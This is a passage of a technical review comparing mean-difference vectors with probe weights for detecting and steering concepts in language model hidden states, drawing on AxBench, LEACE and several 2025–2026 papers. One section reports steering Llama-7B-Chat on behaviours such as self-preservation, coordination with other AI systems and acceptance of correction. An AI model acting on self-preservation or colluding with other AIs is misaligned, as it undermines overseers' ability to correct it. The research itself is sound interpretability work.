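Changing the units of one dimension can be just as harmful. Pahde and colleagues multiplied the horizontal values by 1,000. The mean difference along that axis grew by a factor of 1,000, but the classifier's weight shrank by the same factor, because the smaller weight gives the same scores as before. Suppose the weights were originally (1, 0.01), which is less than one degree from the horizontal. After the change, they would be (0.001, 0.01), which is about 84 degrees from it.

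Standardising the data gives every dimension the same variance, so the classifier no longer gives dimensions smaller weights because they vary more. But steering happens in the original space, and converting the weights back to that space divides each one by its dimension's standard deviation. This keeps the scores correct but makes the weights small again in the dimensions where hidden states vary most.

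A tilted direction can also make a sensitivity test misleading. In another simulation, Pahde and colleagues used a classifier whose output is the first coordinate minus the second, and a concept that raises both coordinates equally. Adding the concept doesn't change the output, so a test of the output's sensitivity to the concept should return zero. It did at every noise angle when they used the mean difference as the concept direction. When they used the weights of a concept classifier instead, the measured sensitivity depended on the direction of the noise.

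Pahde and colleagues also tested real image networks by inserting concepts into pictures, such as a timestamp printed on photographs of skin lesions. They compared the network's activations for the same picture with and without the concept, which gave them a known direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and on all three datasets with controlled concepts, the mean difference was closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, although the support vector machine separated the pictures better. This measure somewhat favours the mean difference, because the known direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. The result shows that averaging recovers the shift well despite unrelated variation, but not which direction the later layers respond to. They recommend filters for detecting whether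 a concept is present.

### More dimensions than examples

In practice, the classifier often has far too little data to find the best direction. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on roughly 1,200 city statements, and each hidden state of LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions. Finding weights that give every true training statement a score of exactly 1 and every false one a score of exactly −1 means solving about 1,200 equations with 5,120 unknowns. Unless the hidden states are linearly dependent, there are infinitely many solutions, spread over about 3,900 dimensions. The same would be true if the labels were assigned at random.

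Perfect accuracy on the training data barely constrains a probe's direction. Suppose the data has one true example at (1, 0, 0) and one false example at (−1, 0, 0). Any direction with a positive first entry separates them, including (0.01, 1, 0), which is more than 89 degrees from the mean difference. Both examples are zero in the second dimension, so the data gives no evidence that the large weight there is useless. That weight will affect the probe's output when a new example has a nonzero value in that dimension.

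The Fisher discriminant has the same problem. With fewer examples than dimensions, there are directions along which the training examples of a class don't vary, and the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker fix this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix, which is like adding a little scatter in every direction. As that multiple shrinks towards zero, the discriminant's direction approaches the part of the mean difference that is perpendicular to all the scatter within the training classes. Along this direction all the true training statements have one score and all the false ones have another, so the classifier separates them perfectly, but only because a small sample happened not to vary there.

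This cause of the gap should fade with more data, but the tilt from covariance should remain. With enough examples, a probe's weights would settle near the discriminant rather than the mean difference.

### Which direction does training choose?

When a direction separates the training examples perfectly, logistic regression has no finite best solution. Every score already has the correct sign, so doubling all the weights doubles every score and reduces every penalty. For example, the penalty is 0.018 for a correct score of 4 and 0.0003 for a correct score of 8. An unconstrained optimiser would therefore keep increasing the weights forever.

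The direction of the weights nevertheless converges. Marks and Tegmark cite a 2018 proof by Soudry and colleagues that it approaches the maximum-margin separator, the boundary with the widest empty strip between the two classes. This happens because the penalty for an example with a large score is roughly e^(−score). If the weights have grown until one example scores 10 and another 30, the first penalty is about half a billion times the second. Almost all the remaining penalty comes from the examples closest to the boundary, so the optimiser can only reduce it further by moving the boundary away from them. The final direction therefore depends on these few examples, whereas the mean difference gives equal weight to every example in a class.

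Researchers usually prevent the weights from growing by adding a penalty on their squared length, known as a ridge penalty, whose strength is λ. This penalty also changes the direction. As λ approaches zero, the direction approaches the maximum-margin one. If λ is very large, the weights stay close to zero and the probe gives every example nearly the same probability, namely the share π of true examples. Setting the derivative of the total penalty to zero then gives

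w ≈ π(1 − π)Δ / λ,

which points along the mean difference. A logistic-regression probe can thus lie anywhere on a path between the maximum-margin direction and the mean difference, depending on a setting that many papers mention only in passing. If the researcher standardises the hidden states first, the same holds in the standardised coordinates.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show how much the penalty strength can matter. They examined a logistic-regression truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with three penalty strengths and with no penalty. Its accuracy on the training data was between 0.98 and 1.00 in all four cases. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites hidden states as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary, to list the 30 features with the largest weights in the probe.

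The comparison uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. Compared with the probe without a penalty, the index was 0.62 for the weakest penalty, 0.43 for the middle one and 0.07 for the strongest. For lists of 30, these values mean 23, 18 and 4 shared features. The probe with the strongest penalty and the probe without one therefore had almost entirely different top features, although their accuracies were indistinguishable. These are training accuracies, so the probes may have differed more in accuracy on new statements.

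Tiwari and colleagues concluded that "the features the probe relies on" had no clear meaning for this probe, and left the probe out of their main experiment on which features the model uses. They replaced it with a truth direction that has no such setting. This direction comes from predicting the hidden states from two labels, whether the statement is true and whether it contains a negation, and keeping the part associated with truth. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, this is a forward model and the direction is a pattern. It still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. A pattern can therefore classify very well when the other main source of variation is known and accounted for.

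### How much do probe weights vary with the data?

The choice of training examples can also shift a probe's direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas divided each task's questions into five parts and trained every probe five times, leaving out a different part each time. They then compared the two versions of each probe whose directions differed most. The median cosine between the two versions' weights was 0.82 for LLaMA and 0.84 for Qwen, or angles of about 35 and 33 degrees. For the mean difference, the median was 0.99, or about 8 degrees.

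Any two of the five versions share three quarters of their training questions, so probes trained on entirely separate questions would probably agree less. But Mehrafarin and Konstas chose the penalty separately for each version, which may have added to the differences.

These probes also had more data than most. A typical task with 250 questions gave LLaMA's probes more than 10,000 training examples, judging by the average numbers of states. That is about three times the number of dimensions in a hidden state, so probe weights can evidently be unstable even when examples outnumber dimensions. But hidden states from the same chain of reasoning resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent examples would. We can't tell from these measurements how much of the wide angle between the weights and the mean difference is due to covariance and how much to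 a shortage of independent data.

### What a ridge penalty can and can't repair

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) hold that a probe's direction must be stable if it will be used for steering. They train a logistic-regression probe with a ridge penalty and tune the penalty's strength on held-out examples, separately for each model, layer and concept. They compared this probe with the mean difference and other methods on six models and six datasets, covering concepts such as sarcasm, hate speech and factual truth.

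To measure stability, they dropped a random fifth of the labelled examples, recomputed the direction and repeated this 20 times, then averaged the absolute cosines between the resulting directions. Over 18 combinations of model and dataset, the median was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. Tuning also raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points over all layers. The mean difference was more stable than the tuned probe on average, but its accuracy was 7.2 points lower over all layers and 4.0 points lower at the best layer. The accuracy gap varied a good deal between concepts. At the best layer, the mean difference classified statements about cities well, and in some models it matched or slightly beat the probe, but on sarcasm it was several points less accurate in every model.

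A mathematical model accompanies these experiments. Gao and colleagues assume Gaussian data with the same variance in every direction, and labels that depend on one true direction through a logistic curve. They let the number of examples n and the number of dimensions p grow together at a fixed ratio. The learned weights then split into a part of length α along the true direction and a part of length σ at right angles to it, which is noise from the finite sample. Both lengths depend on the penalty λ and on n/p. If two probes come from separate samples, their noise parts are nearly at right angles to each other, so the cosine between the probes is about

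α² / (α² + σ²).

Two such probes would have a cosine of only 0.5 when α equals σ, and 0.9 when α is three times σ.

In Gao and colleagues' model, accuracy and stability don't conflict, although they describe the penalty as a way to balance one against the other. Both depend on the learned weights only through the ratio of α to σ, and both rise with that ratio. A penalty that makes the probe more accurate therefore makes it more stable too, which agrees with what tuning did in the experiments.

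The model assumes that hidden states vary equally in all directions. When they don't, stability and accuracy can conflict, because a very strong penalty pulls the probe towards the mean difference, which is more stable but doesn't account for the covariance. That would fit the experiments, where the mean difference was more stable but less accurate. The theory therefore covers only the effect of limited data, not how covariance tilts the best classifier away from the mean difference.

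If the theory is right, accuracy for a given model should depend mainly on the ratio of examples to dimensions. Gao and colleagues tested this on real hidden states by varying the number of examples in 12 settings and comparing the measured accuracies with a prediction based on the theory. The two matched fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.90, though the researchers chose the penalty that gave the best match.

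The steering results in the same paper are weaker evidence of which direction is better. Gao and colleagues pushed hidden states along the probe's direction until the probe gave the concept a probability of at least 0.9999, or at most 0.0001 when steering away from it. This worked every time in all the cases they report, as it must if the step is large enough. They acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee good text. In a separate test, where a language model graded the steered output, their method controlled sentiment more strongly than one that averages many probe directions, but the test didn't include the mean difference.

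## When should the mean difference steer better, and when should it not?

The covariance of the hidden states explains why a probe's direction differs from the mean difference, but which of the two steers better depends on the later layers.

### The effect of a small push

A small push u changes the model's preference for TRUE over FALSE, or any other behaviour, by about

g·u = (length of g) × (length of u) × cos θ,

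where g is the gradient of that behaviour and θ is the angle between g and u. For a given length, the best push points along g. But a probe comes from labels and the mean difference comes from averages of hidden states, so neither of them is g. The same data are compatible with any g at all.

In the two-dimensional example, the mean difference is (1, 0) and the discriminant, scaled to length 1, is (0.74, −0.67). The table gives the effect of a push of length 1 for three possible gradients, also scaled to length 1:

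| What the later layers read | Push along the mean difference | Push along the discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.74 |
| (0.74, −0.67), the discriminant | 0.74 | 1 |
| (0.45, 0.89), from (0.5, 1) | 0.45 | −0.27 |

In the last case, steering with the best classifier makes the model less likely to answer TRUE. Later layers that read (0.5, 1) would classify truth poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.60, but still better than chance.

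The results on LLaMA-2-13B count against the second row, even though training rewards accurate predictions and a layer that uses the truth of a statement would benefit from cancelling unrelated variation, as the discriminant does. If the later layers responded linearly, adding the whole mean difference to false statements would exactly close the gap between the classes, giving a normalised indirect effect of 1. This holds whatever g is, because g·Δ is the difference between the average readings of true and false statements. Under Marks and Tegmark's step rule, the logistic-regression direction would also reach 1 if the later layers read that direction. The measured effects towards TRUE were 0.77 for the mean difference and 0.13 for the logistic-regression direction. The comparison is rough, since the directions came from a different dataset than the test statements.

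Sadeghi and Becker tested a simple version of the gradient account on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They assumed that the behaviour responds only to the part of a push along the mean difference. A direction's effect should then depend on its cosine with the mean difference and on how hard one can push before side effects reach a fixed level. For 14 directions between a regularised discriminant and the mean difference, the correlations between predicted and measured effects were 0.91 to 1.00, though high correlations are easy to get when both curves mostly rise.

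For truthfulness, the predicted effect of steering with a direction near the best probe was 0.38 times that of the mean difference in LLaMA, and the measured ratio was 0.21. In Qwen the predicted ratio was 0.33 and the measured ratio was 0.25. In Gemma the measured ratio was 0.64, about twice the predicted 0.33. Sadeghi and Becker attribute the Gemma result to a large component of its mean difference that neither helps detect the concept nor steers the model.

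Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how much probability four models give to words typical of each of 50 concepts. They split the first-order effect of a push into three factors. Capacity is how strongly the push changes the model's output in any way. Responsiveness is how readily the concept's words can gain probability in the given context. Alignment is the correlation between the words that the push promotes and the concept's words. The models' outputs were sensitive to effectively only 23 to 47 directions, or about 1% of the dimensions.

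At equal length, mean differences had 26% more capacity than linear probes and 90% more than random directions. This could explain why they steer better at equal length, but not why they would steer better at equal side effects. For a small push, the Kullback-Leibler divergence grows with the square of the capacity, so a direction with more capacity also disturbs the output more. If two pushes cause the same divergence in the same context, the difference in capacity cancels out, and only a difference in alignment can make one steer better than the other.

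The mean difference fails to steer when it is nearly perpendicular to g. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a test on 24 binary concepts in which a measure of how well a concept lines up with the model's output matrix predicted the largest steering effect, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Steering with the mean difference had no effect when a concept was present in the hidden states but not aligned with the output.

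### A guarantee when the gradient is unknown

A researcher who has only labelled examples must choose a push without knowing g. In a blog post for EleutherAI, Belrose showed that the mean difference is the safest choice in one precise sense.

Suppose the model computes its own version of the concept from the hidden state h with a linear predictor, g·h + c. The researcher doesn't know g or c, and assumes only that this predictor would guess the researcher's labels with a lower average penalty than the best constant guess. The penalty can be cross-entropy or any other convex function that falls as the score moves towards the correct label. Belrose's theorem is that, among all pushes of length 1, the one along the mean difference has the largest worst-case effect on such a predictor.

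The proof begins by showing that g·Δ must be positive. If it were zero or negative, true examples would score no higher on average than false ones. Replacing every score with its class average can't increase the average penalty, because the penalty is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average then never lowers the scores of true examples or raises those of false ones, so it can't increase the penalty either. A constant guess would therefore do at least as well as the predictor, which contradicts the assumption.

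Conversely, any vector with a positive dot product with Δ can be made to beat the best constant guess by rescaling it and adding a constant term. The possible gradients therefore point in every direction on Δ's side of the space. A push along Δ has a positive effect for all of them, while a push in any other direction has a negative effect for at least one, so its worst case is worse.

In the two-dimensional example, the possible gradients are all the vectors with a positive first entry. The discriminant steers the wrong way for gradients in a 42-degree wedge, which includes (0.5, 1). If every direction in the half-plane is equally likely, the chance of this is 23%. The same calculation works in any number of dimensions. Mehrafarin and Konstas found an angle of 73 degrees for typical LLaMA probes, which would make the chance 41%.

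The theorem covers noisy or slightly wrong labels because it doesn't require them to match the model's concept. For example, a researcher might label statements by whether they are true, while the model tracks what most people believe. The mean difference still steers in the right direction if the model's predictor scores the statements labelled true higher on average. With equal numbers of true and false statements, flipping a random tenth of the labels in each class shortens the expected mean difference by a fifth without changing its direction.

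But the condition fails if the model uses how closely a city and a country are associated and every statement in the dataset contains "not". The mean difference then pushes the model's predictor the wrong way.

### How far does the guarantee reach?

The guarantee covers the sign of the effect, not its size. Some possible gradients are very short or almost perpendicular to Δ, so the worst-case effect of the mean difference is only just above zero.

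A direction with a good worst-case effect also needn't have a good average effect. The average depends on which gradients are likely, and the theorem makes no assumption about that. If all gradients on Δ's side are equally likely, the mean difference is also the best choice on average. If training has made the later layers read the feature efficiently, the likely gradients cluster around the discriminant, and a probe of the same length would have a larger average effect.

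The mean difference is the only direction that can't have the wrong sign, whether we limit a push by its length or by some other measure of size. Once g is known, however, the strongest direction depends on which measure we use.

Linearity is the most doubtful assumption. A linear predictor has the same gradient at every hidden state, so a fixed push should always move the behaviour the same way. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety with a fixed vector built to favour correct answers. The vector instead pushed the model towards whichever of the two answers it already gave more probability, even when that answer was wrong. Shafran and Geva likewise found that a direction can suppress its own concept in contexts where its alignment is low.

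The gradient also changes with steering strength. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the strength increases. A linear estimate made at one strength can therefore be far off at another.

### Erasing a concept

If two classes have the same mean, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues proved this, along with the converse, in *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing concepts from hidden states. With two classes, a linear edit therefore erases the concept exactly when it maps the mean difference to zero.

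Many edits do this. LEACE uses the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by the average squared distance. For two classes, the method replaces h by

h − Δ · (v·(h − μ)) / (v·Δ),

where μ is the average of all hidden states and v is the inverse of their total covariance times Δ. The vector v points along the Fisher discriminant. LEACE thus uses both directions, the discriminant to decide how much to subtract and the mean difference as the direction of the subtraction.

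In the two-dimensional example with equal numbers of true and false statements, this changes the first entry of h to 0.5 + 0.9h₂, where h₂ is the second entry. The average squared change is 0.44. Setting the first entry to its average would prevent linear predictors from recovering the label just as well, but the average squared change would be 1.25. The discriminant allows a smaller edit because it preserves the variation that the two entries share, which is unrelated to truth.

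However, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal means don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose every false statement scores 0, while two thirds of true statements score −1 and one third score 2. Both classes average 0, but a random true statement outscores a random false one only a third of the time, so the AUROC is 1/3. Later nonlinear layers could also use such differences in distribution.

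### A change of geometry at the last layer

So far, the best push has been the one with the largest effect for its length. A researcher who also wants to leave other concepts alone may need a different vector. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how the two are related at the last layer, where only the unembedding remains. The unembedding matrix contains a vector γ for each word, and

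log (P(queen) / P(king)) = h·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

Suppose "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman", and similar pairs all differ along the same direction. This direction can be used to detect gender, because the log odds depend linearly on the score along it. It is also the gradient of those log odds, so adding it to h raises "queen" relative to "king" more than any other push of the same size. But it may overlap with the directions of other concepts. If gender has the direction (1, 0) and language has (0.6, 0.8), a push of (1, 0) changes gender by 1 and language by 0.6. A push of (0.8, −0.6) changes gender by 0.8 and does not change language.

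Park, Choe and Veitch therefore require a steering vector to have a zero dot product with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of the target. Finding the directions of all those concepts is impractical. Instead they assume that one concept reveals nothing about the other when someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary. Learning that a random word is French, for example, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

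steering vector = Cov(γ)^(−1) × detection vector,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. They call the corresponding replacement for the dot product the causal inner product. Under it, independent concepts are at right angles, and a concept's detection and steering vectors become two descriptions of the same direction. The derivation doesn't determine the inner product completely, and Park, Choe and Veitch chose the simplest version without a principled reason to prefer it.

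In a test on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, the directions for most pairs of 27 concepts were nearly at right angles. Steering towards "female" after the words "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually moved "king" out of the top five. In a related test, the same kind of steering raised the log odds of "queen" against "king" but did not change the log odds of "King" against "king".

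This formula is easy to confuse with the Fisher discriminant because both multiply by an inverse covariance. The discriminant uses the covariance of hidden states to turn a mean difference into a detector, whereas the causal inner product uses the covariance of unembedding vectors to turn a detector into a steering vector. The two steps would undo each other only if these covariances were suitably related. The mean difference equals the steering vector, up to length, if it comes from pairs of texts that differ only in the target concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Such pairs are hard to find, and two sets of ordinary labelled texts usually differ in other ways too.

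Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, criticise the tests with log odds. "King" and "king" can keep the same odds against each other while both lose probability to an unrelated word. They also object to adding a probe's weights to a hidden state at all. A probe is a rule for turning states into scores, so its weights don't specify a displacement unless one assumes ordinary Euclidean geometry. Their alternative, dual steering, takes small steps v that solve

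Cov(γ | h) v = ε w,

where w holds the probe's weights, ε is a small number, and the covariance weights each word by its current probability. The right step therefore changes with the context. They prove that, if a state with a given probe score and the smallest possible divergence from the original predictions exists, it lies along the path that dual steering follows.

In tests on Gemma-3-4B and an image-text model, dual steering preserved unrelated predictions better than adding the same vector directly. Direct addition also often kept the divergence on unrelated words low when the vector was the mean difference of hidden states, though it could reorder those words. This modestly supports steering with the mean difference, but only at the last layer. Neither paper works out the geometry of the middle layers, where researchers usually steer.

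### Matching states instead of behaviour

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, favour the mean difference for a different reason. They consider pairs of texts with the same question, where the answer in the positive text shows the desired behaviour and the answer in the negative text doesn't. They look for the single vector that, when added to every negative hidden state, minimises the average squared distance to its positive partner. The solution is the mean difference, because the average of a set of points minimises the squared distance to them. But this objective doesn't account for how later layers use the hidden state, so a component that has no effect on the model's answer counts as much as an equally large one that controls it.

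In experiments on seven behaviours in Llama-7B-Chat, including refusal and self-preservation, steering with the mean difference always gave the desired answer to multiple-choice questions a higher average probability than steering with the classifier direction. For refusal, the average was 87.5% with the mean difference and 79.2% with the classifier direction. For coordination with other AI systems, it was 68.9% and 41.7%.

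Part of this gap may come from the length of the steering vectors. Im and Li scaled the classifier direction to one standard deviation and multiplied it by at most three, whereas Li and colleagues had used a multiplier of 15 for probe weights, although they steered individual attention heads. For one behaviour, willingness to accept correction, Im and Li observed that the classifier and mean-difference vectors pointed in similar directions, but the classifier's was much shorter. The result for that behaviour is therefore little evidence about which direction is better.

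The results were less consistent for open-ended answers. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10, and each method's score was the difference in ratings between steering towards the behaviour and steering away from it. The mean difference did best on four behaviours and the classifier on three, sometimes by a wide margin. For acceptance of correction, the classifier scored 7.58 and the mean difference scored 2.28.

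Im and Li also looked separately at questions where the unsteered model already preferred the desired answer. Steering with the mean difference lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. Steering with the classifier's direction raised it for all seven, by 1 to 12 points. If the gradient were constant, the same vector couldn't help on some questions and harm on others. Yu and colleagues found the reverse pattern, in which steering strengthened the answer that the model already preferred. Evidently, the way the gradient varies depends on the task and the vector.

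### Do probe directions lead to unfamiliar hidden states?

Moving along a classifier's weights is the shortest way to cross its boundary, and *Genesis Steering* (2026) uses this fact to justify its steering direction. One hypothesis is that probes steer badly because this path passes through states the model rarely produces. This could happen because the discriminant favours directions in which hidden states vary little or, in a small sample, not at all.

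The Mahalanobis distance makes this idea precise by counting a push as longer when hidden states naturally vary little in its direction. In the two-dimensional example, a push of length 1 has a Mahalanobis length of 2.3 along the mean difference and 3.2 along the discriminant. If we limit the Mahalanobis length of a push instead of its ordinary length, the best push becomes Σg. When the later layers read the discriminant, which is the case that most favours the probe, Σg is a multiple of the mean difference, so the mean difference would still steer best. In the example, however, it beats the discriminant by only about 2%.

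There is little direct evidence for the hypothesis, and the mean difference can have the same problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common ways of altering hidden states, one of which used mean differences. All three produced states that differed from natural ones by more than natural states differ from each other. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if the altered state activates a pathway that natural inputs don't use, because the behaviour may then change as expected for the wrong reason. The paper didn't compare mean differences with probe directions.

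Any kind of straight-line steering may have this problem. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes experiments with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". Steering along the curved surface where the natural hidden states lie produced outputs more like an unsteered model's than steering in a straight line did.

Existing comparisons of probes and mean differences suggest that probe directions are weak more than disruptive. Sadeghi and Becker could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along the probe end of their range as along the mean difference before reaching the same side effect on neutral text. If probe directions took the model into states it couldn't handle, a smaller push should have been enough to produce that side effect. Shafran and Geva measured a lower capacity for probes, which also suggests that probe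 directions are weak. Later layers may respond little to directions in which hidden states seldom vary, since they have few occasions to use those directions during training.

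## What does AxBench show about methods that detect and methods that steer?

The early comparisons on LLaMA tested only one concept, truth, so they couldn't show how often methods that detect a concept well fail to steer it well. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues released AxBench, a benchmark that scores methods on both detection and steering for 500 concepts, from everyday topics to features of mathematics and computer code. On average, the mean difference and a linear probe detected these concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high at steering.

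### How the benchmark works

Wu and colleagues used two layers of each of two Google models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Their concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that lists the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with short, automatically written labels. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 answers to instructions as training examples, half of which included the concept.

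The detection test used new texts. Some were hard negatives, which contain words associated with the concept in an unrelated sense. If the concept were baseball, a hard negative might describe a bat flying out of a cave. A detector that only picked up the word "bat" would score this text too high.

For the steering test, the Gemma models answered ordinary instructions while a steering method pushed them towards the concept. GPT-4o-mini then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it contained the concept, how well it addressed the instruction and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

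3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

or 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, for example. A well-written answer that never mentions the concept scores 0, and so does a string of repeated concept words. Each concept had ten instructions. Five served to choose the steering strength and the other five to compute the score.

The lowest score above 0 is 1, which an answer gets when all three of its ratings are 1. An average of 0.24 therefore means that at least 76% of the answers scored 0, not that most of them contained a faint trace of the concept.

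### Two rankings

Besides the mean difference and the probe, the benchmark covers two methods based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which data vary most. One applies PCA to the hidden states of examples with the concept, and the other, LAT, applies it to differences between hidden states from examples with and without the concept. The supervised steering vector is trained so that adding it to the model's hidden states makes the model more likely to write the example answers. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a direction for detection and steering together.

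AxBench chose SAE features in two ways. One was to take the feature whose Neuronpedia label had supplied the concept, and the other was to take the one that best classified the training examples. For comparison, AxBench also included prompting, which means asking a language model in words to look for the concept or to write about it. The table gives averages over the four combinations of model and layer.

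| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature, chosen by classification | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The rank correlation between the two columns, excluding prompting, is about 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. This figure is calculated from the averages in the table, and Wu and colleagues don't report it. With only eight methods, the correlation would have to be above roughly 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. Most of the disagreement comes from two methods, the probe and the supervised steering vector. Without them, the correlation among the other six is 0.77. The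 table is therefore poor evidence that detection and steering are unrelated in general, but it contains clear cases in which a good detector steers badly.

The probe is the most relevant of these cases. It ties with the mean difference on detection, but the mean difference scored higher at steering in all four settings on Wu and colleagues' public leaderboard. The gap was largest at layer 20 of the larger model (0.322 against 0.108) and smallest at layer 31 of the same model (0.158 against 0.099). Each answer scores either 0 or between 1 and 2, so the averages across the four settings imply that between 12% and 24% of answers steered with the mean difference scored above 0, compared with between 5% and 10% for the probe.

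As in Marks and Tegmark's results on LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that steered better did not classify worse. The small training set may explain why the probe was no better at detection. A probe outperforms the mean difference by correcting for covariance, and 144 texts is a small sample for estimating the covariance of hidden states with 2,304 or 3,584 dimensions.

Wrong labels may also have affected the results. Wu and colleagues computed both directions from all the tokens in a text, so "the" counted as an example of baseball if it appeared in an answer about baseball. Belrose's theorem allows for many such wrong labels for steering with the mean difference, but it gives no such guarantee for a probe.

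### Separate vectors for reading and writing

An SAE doesn't have to use one direction for both jobs. Its encoder reads the hidden state h and computes an activation for each feature,

activation = e·h + b,

which it sets to 0 if the result falls below a threshold. Here e is the feature's encoder vector and b is a constant. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state by multiplying each feature's decoder vector by its activation and adding everything up, along with a constant vector. Training adjusts both parts so that the rebuilt state comes close to the original while only a few features are active at a time. Detection uses the encoder, and steering adds the decoder vector.

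A feature's encoder and decoder vectors have to differ when features overlap. Suppose hidden states are sums of two features with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Two units of the first feature and one of the second give the state (2.8, 0.6). The dot product of this state with the first decoder vector is 2.8, which is too high because the second feature contributes 0.8. The encoder vector (1, −1.33) gives 2.8 − 0.8 = 2, the correct amount. But it would be a bad vector to steer with, because adding it to the state raises the first feature by 2.8 units and lowers the second by 2.2. Adding the decoder vector raises the first by one unit and leaves the second unchanged.

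In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relate this to Haufe and colleagues' work on brain recordings. They treat the SAE's encoder as the part that detects and its decoder as the part that generates, so they take the decoder vectors as the SAE's representations of concepts. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, the encoder vector acts as a filter and the decoder vector as a pattern.

On AxBench, SAEs steered poorly even when their features were chosen to detect the concepts well. Choosing features by classification instead of by label raised the average AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The low AUROC of the features chosen by label suggests that many Neuronpedia labels describe their features badly.

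Selecting a sparse autoencoder feature by how well it classifies tests only what its encoder detects. Steering uses the feature's decoder vector, which was trained to reconstruct hidden states, regardless of how later layers use them. Having a separate steering vector avoids the tilt that a detection direction gets from cancelling other features. But like the mean difference, the decoder vector is not a gradient of the model's behaviour.

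### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attributed the poor steering results partly to the choice of features. They applied the model's unembedding matrix to each feature's decoder vector to find the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most directly, then used this list to compute two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on the list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured how probable the highest-ranked token from the list became, with a small correction for its rank.

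In one example, a feature at layer 8 had an input score of 0.82, because it responded to the word "primary", and an output score close to 0. Weak steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

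Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of the two Gemma models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and almost no effect on the output, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. Few features scored high on both, so a feature that is easy to interpret from the texts that activate it is often a poor choice for steering.

Dropping features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them. Steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens before this filtering and about 0.4 more after it. Dropping the same number of features at random made no real difference. This test is somewhat circular because the tokens it counts come from the same list that defines the output score. AxBench is more independent because a judge rates whether the answer contains the concept.

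On AxBench, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (a factor of 1.2). Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had obtained. Arad and colleagues' unfiltered scores were already well above those values, possibly because the instructions differed or the judge was unstable.

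The filtered averages also cover only the features that passed the filter, whereas the scores for the mean difference and ReFT-r1 cover all the concepts. So the filtered SAE score of 0.508, averaged over both layers, isn't directly comparable with the mean difference's 0.240 at the same layers. The filter may also remove the feature for a concept that someone wants to steer towards. But the filtered score does show that the AxBench score for SAEs mixes some good steering vectors with many that hardly work, and that a test of the output that takes little compute can help tell them apart.

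### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen worked on the labels instead. They collected posts that users had tagged with topics like "baseball" from eleven Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. For each feature of an SAE, they measured how often it was active in a post and used this frequency to predict the tags. They discarded rare tags and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 feature-tag pairs that matched best.

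Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features gave AxBench scores close to LoRA's in several cases. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights, scores about 0.6 according to Arad and colleagues. The features scored well above the reference scores for the mean difference, which justifies the paper's claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but prompting still did better.

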